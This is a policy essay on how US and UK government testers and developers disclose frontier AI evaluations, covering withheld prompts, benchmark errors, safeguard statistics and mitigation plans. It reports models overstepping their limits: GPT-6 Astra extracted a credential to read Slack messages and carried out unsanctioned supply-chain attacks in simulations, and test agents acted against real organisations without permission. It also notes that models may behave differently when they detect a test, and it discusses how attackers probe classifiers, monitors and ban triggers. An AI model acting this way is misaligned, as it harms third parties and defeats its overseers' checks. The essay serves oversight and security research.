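CAISI's findings used to reach the public through developers' system cards, even when CAISI published nothing itself. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 had two sections for CAISI, one on biology and one on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity chapter of the July card has sections for Irregular and UK AISI but none for CAISI. So the public learned less from CAISI about the July model, whose release depended on CAISI's evaluation, than about GPT-5.5.

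The explanation may be mundane. CAISI might not have cleared a summary by the day of the general release, when OpenAI published the card. Officials had also told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, and may have applied that instruction to summaries in developers' cards.

The missing results matter because the model could have moved from restricted preview to approval for several reasons. Reviewers might have found a serious jailbreak and seen OpenAI fix it. They might have found nothing and had no reason to wait longer. Or the partners might have used the 13 days to patch their own systems, which would have made the delay useful even if the model stayed the same. Each explanation would justify the approval differently and suggest a different lesson for the next model.

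### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was dangerous enough to meet the company's Critical threshold, which Sol had not reached. *Path to Astra* reports that the model built a complete browser attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also reports that Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

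There is little public evidence of a US review of Astra. In August OpenAI said that it would work with "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations to test the model. A US official later told Politico that American testing came first for every new frontier model, which suggests that Astra went through it. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the review framework was finished but unpublished, CBS News reported. Officials don't appear to have said whether they classed Astra as a covered frontier model, what they tested or whether they asked for changes. Outsiders therefore can't compare how the government treats a model rated High with how it treats one rated Critical.

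OpenAI again published a long system card, and Irregular published its own results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. One of the card's main claims is that Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it keeps more reliably to what people have authorised it to do. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol (34 cases against 73, according to the software security company Socket's article *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). In one flagged case, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages.

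However, UK AISI reported in a 28 September post that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker harms people by tampering with trusted software that they rely on.

The comparison is with OpenAI's own earlier models, so it doesn't show whether Astra is worse than its rivals.

The British result is compatible with OpenAI's, since a model can behave better in routine work and worse in a cyber exercise. OpenAI's simulation used everyday coding work, where serious flags were rare for both models, while UK AISI chose a situation in which an attack was possible and tempting. Socket similarly says that OpenAI's numbers support better behaviour in the settings tested but don't establish that Astra will respect its limits everywhere.

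UK AISI's result also doesn't measure the risk from the product customers use, because it comes from simulations. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own alignment tests have this problem.

Some of this was public before 28 September. Socket's coverage of the launch discussed UK AISI's simulated supply-chain tests, apparently drawing on OpenAI's system card. OpenAI deserves some credit for including an awkward result. But the developer decides how much space to give such a result in its own card, and this one competed for attention with a headline about better alignment. UK AISI's post, published 25 days after the release, made the result its main subject.

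### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Within about ten days of the executive order, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. They also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models internally.

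The story relies on unnamed sources, some of whom saw the halt as a move by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model evaluation. In her quoted reply, a White House spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together, and did not address the instruction.

The gap in published reports was short. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, but it cites the company's market value as of 17 July, so it must have appeared or changed after that. On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model, and they updated it on 12 August.

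The assessments then seem to have stopped again. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* dates the halt to about August. HeadTopics rewrites other outlets' stories, so it is a weak source, but the Kimi K3 update of 12 August is consistent with that date. By November the unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director.

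It is unclear whether the June instruction still holds. As far as is known, officials never publicly withdrew it, yet CAISI published twice in July. The stated reason for the instruction was the work of implementing the order, but the central framework for that work was complete in August, just when the reports stopped. The later gap could therefore have more to do with the missing director, or with the White House office to which staff were informally reporting, according to HeadTopics.

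CAISI's work still reaches the public through partners. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI, and reported results for about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. People can use such a benchmark to compare models, but not to learn why the government let a particular one go on sale.

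### How the two testers publish

CAISI can publish detailed work when its superiors allow it. In 2025 it evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it still refers readers to the resulting report for descriptions of its older benchmarks. In November 2025 it assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyber, software, science and mathematics. The GLM-5.2 report, from the same series, shows how much detail about its methods CAISI can include.

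In its report, CAISI describes each benchmark and how it scored the answers, and marks which tests are public and which are private. It says that it downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers, and it names the chips. It reproduced two of the developer's results to check its set-up for mistakes. It also prints a harmless prompt that the developer had recommended for mathematics questions, and notes that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

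CAISI says its private cyber safeguard test used 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, but it doesn't publish them. It tried the requests without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model.

CAISI's report on a Chinese model includes American models mainly for comparison. On ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits for known flaws, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Readers who want CAISI's measurements of an American model may have to look for them in this report.

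| Model | CAISI's own publication | UK AISI's own publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Comparison scores in the GLM-5.2 report | A post on its cyber capabilities |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No separate report | No separate post; results in OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-6 Astra | No report | A post on supply-chain attacks |
| GLM-5.2 | A 21-page report | Part of a study of how far open models lag |
| Kimi K3 | Joint report with UK AISI | Joint report with CAISI |

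Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI owed its maker no confidentiality. American developers share unreleased models with CAISI under agreements, and they might share less if they expected a public report each time.

American developers have accepted public reports on pre-release reviews before. In November and December 2024, CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI has kept publishing evaluations of American models even though it depends on the developers' goodwill.

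UK AISI's public record isn't complete either. Its cyber results for GPT-5.6 Sol came out in OpenAI's system card, and AISI's own list of posts has no separate evaluation of the model. Still, AISI has published findings that embarrass it. It disclosed in one report that agents in its own cyber tests had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two.

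The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has also published tests of American products. In November it released a report on covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information useful for an attack in less than 12 hours of testing on each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO withheld the prompts and did not link its detailed findings to particular products. It also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the products.

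### The dispute over British access

Because CAISI publishes so little about American models, UK AISI's access to them matters more to the public. That access narrowed in September 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

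Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said ONCD had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request, saying that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation.

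The official's claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra before their general release. The policy may concern only the order of testing. OpenAI was discussing government tests of Astra in August, weeks before the launch, which may have left time for the US to finish testing and the UK to start. But if US testing ends just before a launch, a rule about order would effectively ban British pre-release testing.

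The US government understandably wants to test models first. If a model can break into well-defended systems, officials will want to know before a foreign agency does, even a friendly one. That would justify a short delay for UK AISI, but not keeping the results of the American tests private once the model is on sale.

How much the public loses depends on the kind of model. Once a model is generally available, UK AISI can buy access like anyone else and publish what it finds. But it would have to test the model with its classifiers on, because it needs the developer's help to switch them off. It presumably had that help when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol without them. UK AISI may not be able to test a model like Mythos 5.1 at all, because only approved partners can use it.

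## Why are test prompts withheld, and what can still be checked without them?

CAISI and the GAO both published test results in 2026 without their most sensitive prompts. President Trump went further in Executive Order 14409, which classified the government's whole benchmarking process. The Federal Register text includes no reason for doing so.

There are three good reasons to keep a test prompt secret. It may contain dangerous knowledge or a working jailbreak. It may stop being a fair test once developers have seen it. If a government wrote it, it may reveal which software flaws the government knows about. None of these reasons applies to every prompt, and each can stop applying over time, so someone who cites all three for a whole set of prompts is probably claiming too much.

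### Prompts that are dangerous in themselves

Most requests for harmful help are safe to publish. Anybody can think of asking a model for ransomware, and reading that request doesn't help anybody write ransomware. A prompt is dangerous to publish if it contains the tester's expert knowledge or if its wording gets past a safeguard.

Biology tests are the clearest case of test prompts that contain expert knowledge. To ask a model why a laboratory procedure failed, a tester has to describe the procedure, and the marking guide has to give the remedy. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot complex virology protocols. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much AI models help beginners with biology tasks on a computer, used 60 of the test's questions and required participants to agree not to share them outside the study. That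 agreement also protects the test against contamination, so it doesn't show how dangerous the questions are. Still, anyone who obtained a question and its answer would have a small piece of expert advice on working with viruses.

Testers can reduce the danger by asking about a safer task that requires the same skill. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) separates public chemical and biological tests from private ones. The private high-risk tests cover work on harmful biological agents or on "intentional proxies" for them, which are presumably safer organisms that need similar handling. There is less reason to withhold a question about a proxy, though an expert could still learn from a full set of these questions which steps the tester considers hard.

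*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with a proposed reporting standard and finds that none of the reports gave an example question from a chemical or biological test. The paper suggests that developers may fear revealing something useful to attackers. That fear can justify withholding the real questions, but it doesn't justify giving no example, since a developer could write one about a harmless procedure. Examples matter most for private tests, because outsiders otherwise have little idea what the model had to do.

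A jailbreak is dangerous because it works on a product that people can use now. Blocking it reduces the danger but may not eliminate it, because the same wording may work on another company's model, and nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, and one criterion is how easily someone can obtain the technique, so a jailbreak already widely known online scores higher than one that takes specialist knowledge. By the same logic, hiding a jailbreak protects people only while few of them know it.

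A tester might need to withhold a jailbreak for weeks or months, but a dangerous biology question for decades, because the facts in it stay true.

### Contamination and tuning

Even harmless test questions may be worth withholding, because they can cause contamination if they are published. Contamination means that test questions or answers have got into a model's training data, where they raise its score without making it more capable. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model can solve 40% of questions it hasn't seen. If 30 of the questions leaked and the model solves all of them, it also solves 28 of the other 70, and its score is 58%. A better model that solves 50% without any leak would score lower. Leaving out the leaked questions would recover the true figure, but there is rarely a reliable list of them.

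OpenAI found leaks of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 coding tasks that it had selected from an older set. In each task, the model reads a description of a real problem in an open-source project's code and writes a fix. Tests hidden from the model then check whether the fix works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task, over 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced parts of both the fix and the description when given only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers during the questioning, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed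 too much in the strongest cases.

The company first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter with a specific name, which the task description didn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. Unfair questions can therefore help detect whether a model has already seen the answers, because it is unlikely to pass them otherwise.

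The effect of a leak depends on what the test is for. If officials are testing whether a model can do something dangerous, leaked answers make it look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may face an unwarranted restriction. If they are testing safeguards, a leak makes the model look safer than it is, because a developer that has seen the prompts can train a classifier to block them, and the classifier may still miss the same request in other words. The developer may do this in good faith, since it is expected to fix known failures. I think the case for secrecy is therefore strongest for safeguard tests.

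Public tests work in other industries. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A carmaker that strengthens a car for that crash has probably made it safer in similar ones. A developer that teaches a classifier to block 300 published prompts may have gained much less, because an attacker, unlike a driver, can choose a case that wasn't tested.

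To prevent tuning, the tester has to keep the prompts from the developer as well as from the public. This is difficult because anybody who tests a model on the developer's own servers sends the developer the prompts, and has to trust it not to train on them. Some developers have more direct access. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In the hardest tier, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used for scoring, with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch kept the other 20 to itself, so it can compare an OpenAI model's results on the two groups. A much better score on the 28 would suggest a leak.

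Contamination is no longer a concern once the tester stops using the test, and the tester could then publish every harmless question in it. For tests still in use, OpenAI recommends password-protecting the files and adding canary strings. These are distinctive runs of characters that work only if developers search for them when cleaning their training data.

### Flaws that a government knows about

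A government that tests a model on its own computers has another reason for secrecy. In June 2026 an unnamed US official said that one of Anthropic's models had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic had run the exercise with US intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had said at a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official said that finding the flaws within hours did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

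On either account, the records would be valuable to an enemy. A prompt from such an exercise might name a system, list its software and tell the model where to look for flaws. The agency would have to keep the prompt secret at least until it had repaired the flaw, and longer if other agencies ran the same software. An intelligence agency may also want to leave a flaw in foreign systems unrepaired so that it can exploit it, in which case the prompt could stay secret indefinitely.

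However, this reason applies only to prompts that depend on secret flaws. A test built from publicly catalogued flaws, such as ExploitBench, reveals little about what the government knows, and CAISI published ExploitBench scores in its GLM-5.2 report. The choice of flaws might still reveal something, for example if half the questions concerned one manufacturer's routers. Officials haven't described the contents of the classified benchmark, so outsiders can't judge how much of it needs this protection.

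Officials can also hide tests for reasons unrelated to security. NIST never published its report on a red-teaming exercise held in October 2024. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The sources may be wrong, but a general rule of secrecy would make such a motive hard to detect.

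### Errors in private and public tests

Mistakes in a private test are harder to find because few people can see the problems. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the FrontierMath problems. In May 2026, Epoch disclosed in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected version, released on 12 June, that addressed errors in 42% of problems. Of the 350 problems, Epoch had corrected 135 and removed 12.

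Epoch's page doesn't break the errors down by type. If many of them were wrong answers in the key, the math test marked correct solutions as failures and made models look weaker than they were. The same mistake would be more serious in a test of whether a model can build a weapon, because it could lead officials to clear a model they should have stopped.

Public tests contain many errors too. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. That rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, and faulty problems are more likely to cause trouble. But those 82 problems alone mean that at least 16% of the 500 in the set were faulty. The most common fault was a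 test that required details the task had never mentioned. For example, one test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name failed.

This happened even though three experts had independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro. The next day, a member of the forum LessWrong published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems from the set, checked with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient and barely checked the feature in question. One test accepted only code that reproduced an old bug in the software, which made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", so a model that wrote correct code would fail.

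OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and 200 were found to be broken. A separate review by human engineers, five to a task, found 249. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

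The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken tasks were all impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. Some models must have passed broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, good guesses or solutions they had seen. Errors in a test can therefore raise or lower scores and don't necessarily cancel out, so nobody can correct a score without knowing which questions were faulty and how.

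Comparing who could check each of the three tests is more useful than ranking them by these percentages, because the auditors used different methods and looked for different faults. Epoch found the errors in its private set itself, and hardly anyone else could have, apart from OpenAI, which could see part of the set. An outsider checked SWE-bench Pro without needing anyone's permission and published a warning more than four months before OpenAI's retraction. Publishing a test lets sceptics check it without waiting for its owner to become suspicious, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified came 18 months after the test was released.

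Even fewer people can critique a classified test, because they need a security clearance as well as the expertise. Checking is also expensive. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press, and audits like OpenAI's need several engineers for every question. The NSA has far more money, but outsiders can't tell whether it spends any on looking for mistakes in its own benchmark.

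### How much a clean result proves

A safeguard that blocks all *n* prompts a tester tries could still have a true failure rate, *p*, above zero, because the tester may have been lucky. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5% and to treat any higher value as implausible. That cutoff is very close to 3/*n*.

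If a tester runs 300 prompts and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, so roughly that many are needed to support a claim of "under 1%". If there is even one failure, the tester needs more prompts to support the same claim.

| Prompts tried | Upper bound on failure rate if none got through | Upper bound if one got through |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
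| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A model could refuse all 30 of the malicious requests in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report and still have a true failure rate of nearly 10% on requests of that type. Thirty requests are enough to tell a weak safeguard from a decent one, but too few to tell a decent one from an excellent one.

Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier is hard to place in this table without the number of prompts tested. The company didn't claim to block every case, so at least one prompt presumably got through. If one out of 200 got through, the observed block rate would be 99.5%, but the true failure rate could be above 2%. If ten out of 10,000 did, the claim would be very well supported. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of prompts tested and the number that got through, neither of which would help an attacker.

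The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, but they often aren't. A tester might write 30 requests and reword each of them ten times. If rewording a request never changes how the safeguard responds, the 300 prompts amount to only 30 independent trials, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

A more basic limit is that the bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. An attacker will look for kinds of prompts the tester didn't think of, rather than drawing at random from the tester's collection.

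### Repeated attempts

A safeguard that rarely fails on a single attempt can still be likely to fail against someone who tries many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

Real attempts are often not independent, which can make the true figure lower or higher. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of prompts but always gives the same result for the same text. An attacker who sends one blocked prompt 100 times will fail every time, while an attacker who tries 100 very different prompts may well find one that works, and can then reuse it every time and share it with others.

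Attackers also learn from refusals. Someone who sees which word triggered a block can avoid it next time, so the tenth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. Account monitoring can counter this because a developer can ban a user after several suspicious requests, but it helps less against an attacker with many accounts.

Epoch AI's mathematics results give a measured example of dependence between attempts, though they concern a model's ability and not its safeguards. GPT-5 Pro attempted the same 48 problems twice, in slightly different set-ups, and solved six each time. If the two runs had been unrelated, they would probably have shared no more than one solved problem and solved about 11 different problems in total. Epoch AI reports a total of eight, so four were solved both times. Most of the problems were beyond the model's reach, and the second attempt added only two to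 the six already solved.

Anthropic's proposed jailbreak scale gives a low ease-of-use score to a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries, because using it takes a lot of human effort. This makes sense when someone types each attempt by hand, but a script can retry with hardly any effort, so the number of retries alone shouldn't reassure anybody much.

For these reasons, a per-prompt block rate is a poor guide to what a determined person can do. A tester could measure that directly by giving 20 skilled people a day each and counting how many get through. If all 20 failed, the success rate among similar attackers could still be as high as 14%, by the same arithmetic used for prompts.

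### What a reader needs to know about a hidden test

Readers who can't see the prompts can still judge a result if the tester gives a few facts about them. The tester can normally do this without printing a dangerous prompt. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller list of these facts for chemical and biological tests.

The tester should first report the number of prompts and the number of failures and attempts for each prompt. It should also say how many prompts are really different and how many are rewordings.

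Readers also need to know how the tester chose the prompts. A random sample of customers' requests shows how often the safeguard fails in ordinary use, while prompts written by experts trying to get past it show something closer to what an attacker would achieve. It also matters whether any of the prompts were used to train the safeguard, since a classifier will do well on examples it has learned from. If the tester dropped some prompts after seeing the results, readers need to know how many and why.

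The amount of effort matters most when testers report finding nothing. A failure to find a jailbreak means little if beginners spent an afternoon looking, but more if specialists who knew how the classifiers worked spent a month. In a capability test, the equivalent of effort is the tools, time and computing power that the model had. Testers can disclose much of this while keeping the questions private. For example, on its page for the corrected FrontierMath, Epoch AI lists the standard instructions to the model, the limit of one million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and the 30-second limit on running code.

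Grading can change a result as much as the questions do. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared SWE-bench's automatic grader with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project. The maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points lower on average than the grader's, even after METR adjusted for their rejection of some of the original human fixes. For a safeguard test, the main question is what counts as a failure. If a model answers a forbidden request but leaves out the crucial step, one grader may record a success for the safeguard and another a failure.

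Finally, a reader needs results for other models on the same prompts, under the same conditions. A score of 60% on a hidden test could be alarming if last year's models scored 10%, but ordinary if they scored 58%. Results for each question are more useful still, and a tester can publish them without revealing the prompts by identifying each question only by number. If every model fails question 17, the question may be flawed. If a weak model passes only the hardest questions, it may have seen the answers.

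## Why is the full mitigation plan withheld, and how well does that protect anyone?

A test result shows how a model or its safeguards handled particular prompts. In a mitigation plan, the developer has to explain why that performance is good enough, what could still go wrong and how it will respond if something does. No full plan for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra is public, though system cards and company posts contain pieces of one.

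The two legitimate reasons for withholding a plan are that publishing it could help attackers and that it could help competitors. Both reasons apply much more to some parts of a plan than to others.

### What a plan contains

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is a short British guide to writing a mitigation plan. A developer following it states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. The developer then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments and justifies its conclusion that these measures are enough.

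*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Three of the paper's six authors were at UK AISI.

The imaginary developer worries about beginners who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. It trains its model to refuse, checks users' identities, and runs classifiers on requests and answers. It bans people who keep making suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also buys jailbreaks, on black markets if necessary, and retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block the ones it has found.

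To measure how well this works, the developer gives red-teamers a set of harmful requests and records how long each person takes to get them answered. It then estimates the harm that attackers would do in a year:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance that an attacker who spends time *t* will succeed, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates *R* for a world without its model and for one with the safeguarded model. The difference is the harm the model adds, which has to stay below a limit, *T*.

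In this calculation, safeguards reduce harm by making attacks take longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 60 answers and can use three a day. With an unprotected model, he would need 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days of work, he would need 60. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 60, the safeguards prevent four-fifths of the successes.

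The developer also promises to correct the situation within a month if the risk is heading for the limit. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary and the simulation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They add that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. Fast threats matter for the American reviews, which have mostly been about cyber capabilities, because a working exploit can do damage soon after a model writes it.

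### Which parts would help an attacker

| Part of the plan | In the published example | Use to an attacker | Use to someone judging the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Beginners with under $30,000 | Low | High: shows which attackers the developer left out |
| Layers of defence | Refusals, identity checks, classifiers, bans, bounty, retraining | Some, though using the product reveals much of it | High: shows whether one failure is enough for disaster |
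| Threshold | A limit on expected harm | Almost none | High: defines "safe enough" |
| Known weaknesses | Holes that red-teamers found, and the time each took | Very high until the developer fixes them | Very high |
| Monitoring signals | Suspicious requests that lead to a suspension or ban | High if exact | Moderate: the detection rate matters more than the trigger |
| Response times | Retraining every 24 hours, correction within a month | Low for slow attacks, higher for fast ones | High |
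| Who decides | The developer, using experts' estimates | Almost none | High |

The limit on harm has the clearest case for publication. It doesn't help an attacker get past a classifier, but without it an outsider can't tell how much risk the developer and the reviewers accepted. Naming the office that can withdraw the model wouldn't help an attacker either. The published example attributes every decision to "the developer", so a reader can't tell, for example, whether the safety staff can overrule the sales staff.

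Response times are a little more sensitive. An attacker who knows that the developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours has a reason to use a new jailbreak quickly. In the example, hurrying would gain him little, because experts had judged that a beginner can't make use of more than three answers a day. Someone stealing data from a company might gain a lot more.

Most users would guess that a developer monitors requests and bans people for repeated suspicious ones, but an attacker who knew exactly how many led to a ban could stop before reaching that number. The developer also has reason to withhold its budget for buying jailbreaks, since a seller who knew the maximum price would ask for it.

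Known weaknesses are the hardest part of the plan to handle because attackers and reviewers both want information about them. An attacker needs the steps for exploiting a weakness, while a reviewer outside the technical team can learn a lot from how many weaknesses remain, how long they took to find and what they give access to.

### Secrecy as a defence

Security specialists have long argued about whether hiding the design of a defence makes it stronger. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs gave the classic answer in 1883, in a set of rules for military ciphers. He wrote that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Only the key has to stay secret. The reasons for this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, are practical. Armies lose equipment, people talk, and changing a key is much easier than inventing a new cipher and distributing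 it to everybody.

A mitigation plan that met this standard would still work after a leak. Clymer and colleagues partly apply the standard by requiring red-teamers to know at least as much about the safeguards as real attackers will. A developer could go further and give its red-teamers the whole plan. If they still needed 40 days, a leak would change little. If seeing the plan made them faster, a risk estimate based on 40 days would be wrong once the plan leaked.

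Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't fully apply to classifiers, though. A good cipher protects a message even from someone who knows everything except the key, and nobody has built a classifier that reliable. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Someone who stole a copy of a classifier could also search for its failures on their own computer, with no limit on attempts and no risk of a ban. So a developer has good reason to guard the classifier itself even if it publishes the design.

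The principle still helps a developer decide which secrets to depend on, namely those it can easily replace. A monitoring trigger is like a key in this respect, because the developer can change it if it leaks. The developer must also keep an unfixed weakness secret, but can't replace it if it leaks, and may have no remedy except to withdraw the model.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why military people and open-source programmers give such different advice about secrecy. Peter Swire, a legal scholar, asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four types of case, shown here with examples from AI added:

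| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: a jailbreak that everyone already knows | Open source: the general design of a classifier |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the exact trigger for an account ban | Information sharing: an unfixed jailbreak that also works on rivals' models |

In the information-sharing case, the best policy is usually to tell only the defenders. Swire thinks public disclosure is most useful when users are many and scattered, and the friendly ones can't be reached separately. Frontier AI is different because a handful of companies run most of the leading models on their own servers. They can tell each other about a jailbreak privately, and their customers don't have to install anything to get the fix. This supports keeping unfixed jailbreaks secret, but only if the companies do tell each other.

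Swire's other main point is that a hidden defence, like a concealed pit in front of a fort, works best the first time someone attacks it. It works much less well if attackers can probe it easily, learn from each attempt and come back, as he says they can with firewalls and mass-market software. When the paper came up on a security mailing list, the security specialist Dave Aitel objected in *Security & Obscurity* (2004) that an attacker can run any program as often as he likes. Swire replied that this isn't true of software on somebody else's computer, where the attacker may not have continuous access.

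A commercial AI model is a mixture of the two, because it runs on somebody else's computer but the owner sells access to it. Anybody can send Fable 5 a request, see whether the classifier blocks it and try another, so attackers will soon learn roughly what it blocks.

Anthropic seems to have accepted this. After Fable 5 returned, the company published a long list of what the model's cyber classifiers are meant to block and allow, from ransomware to ordinary debugging. Attackers could have found out much of this by trying, while security professionals learned from the list which parts of their work the model would refuse. The list also helps outsiders judge the June suspension. Anthropic classes vulnerabilities as low-risk if other widely available models can find them, and as high-risk if only a model like Fable 5 can. By these rules, the seriousness of Amazon's finding depends on whether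 weaker models could do the same.

Monitoring is harder to probe than a classifier, which responds immediately. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and if it closes a user's account a week later, he may not know which of a hundred messages was responsible. He loses an account with each experiment, and identity checks make the next one harder to get. Swire's paper includes secret surveillance among the cases where secrecy may improve security, and this looks like one of them.

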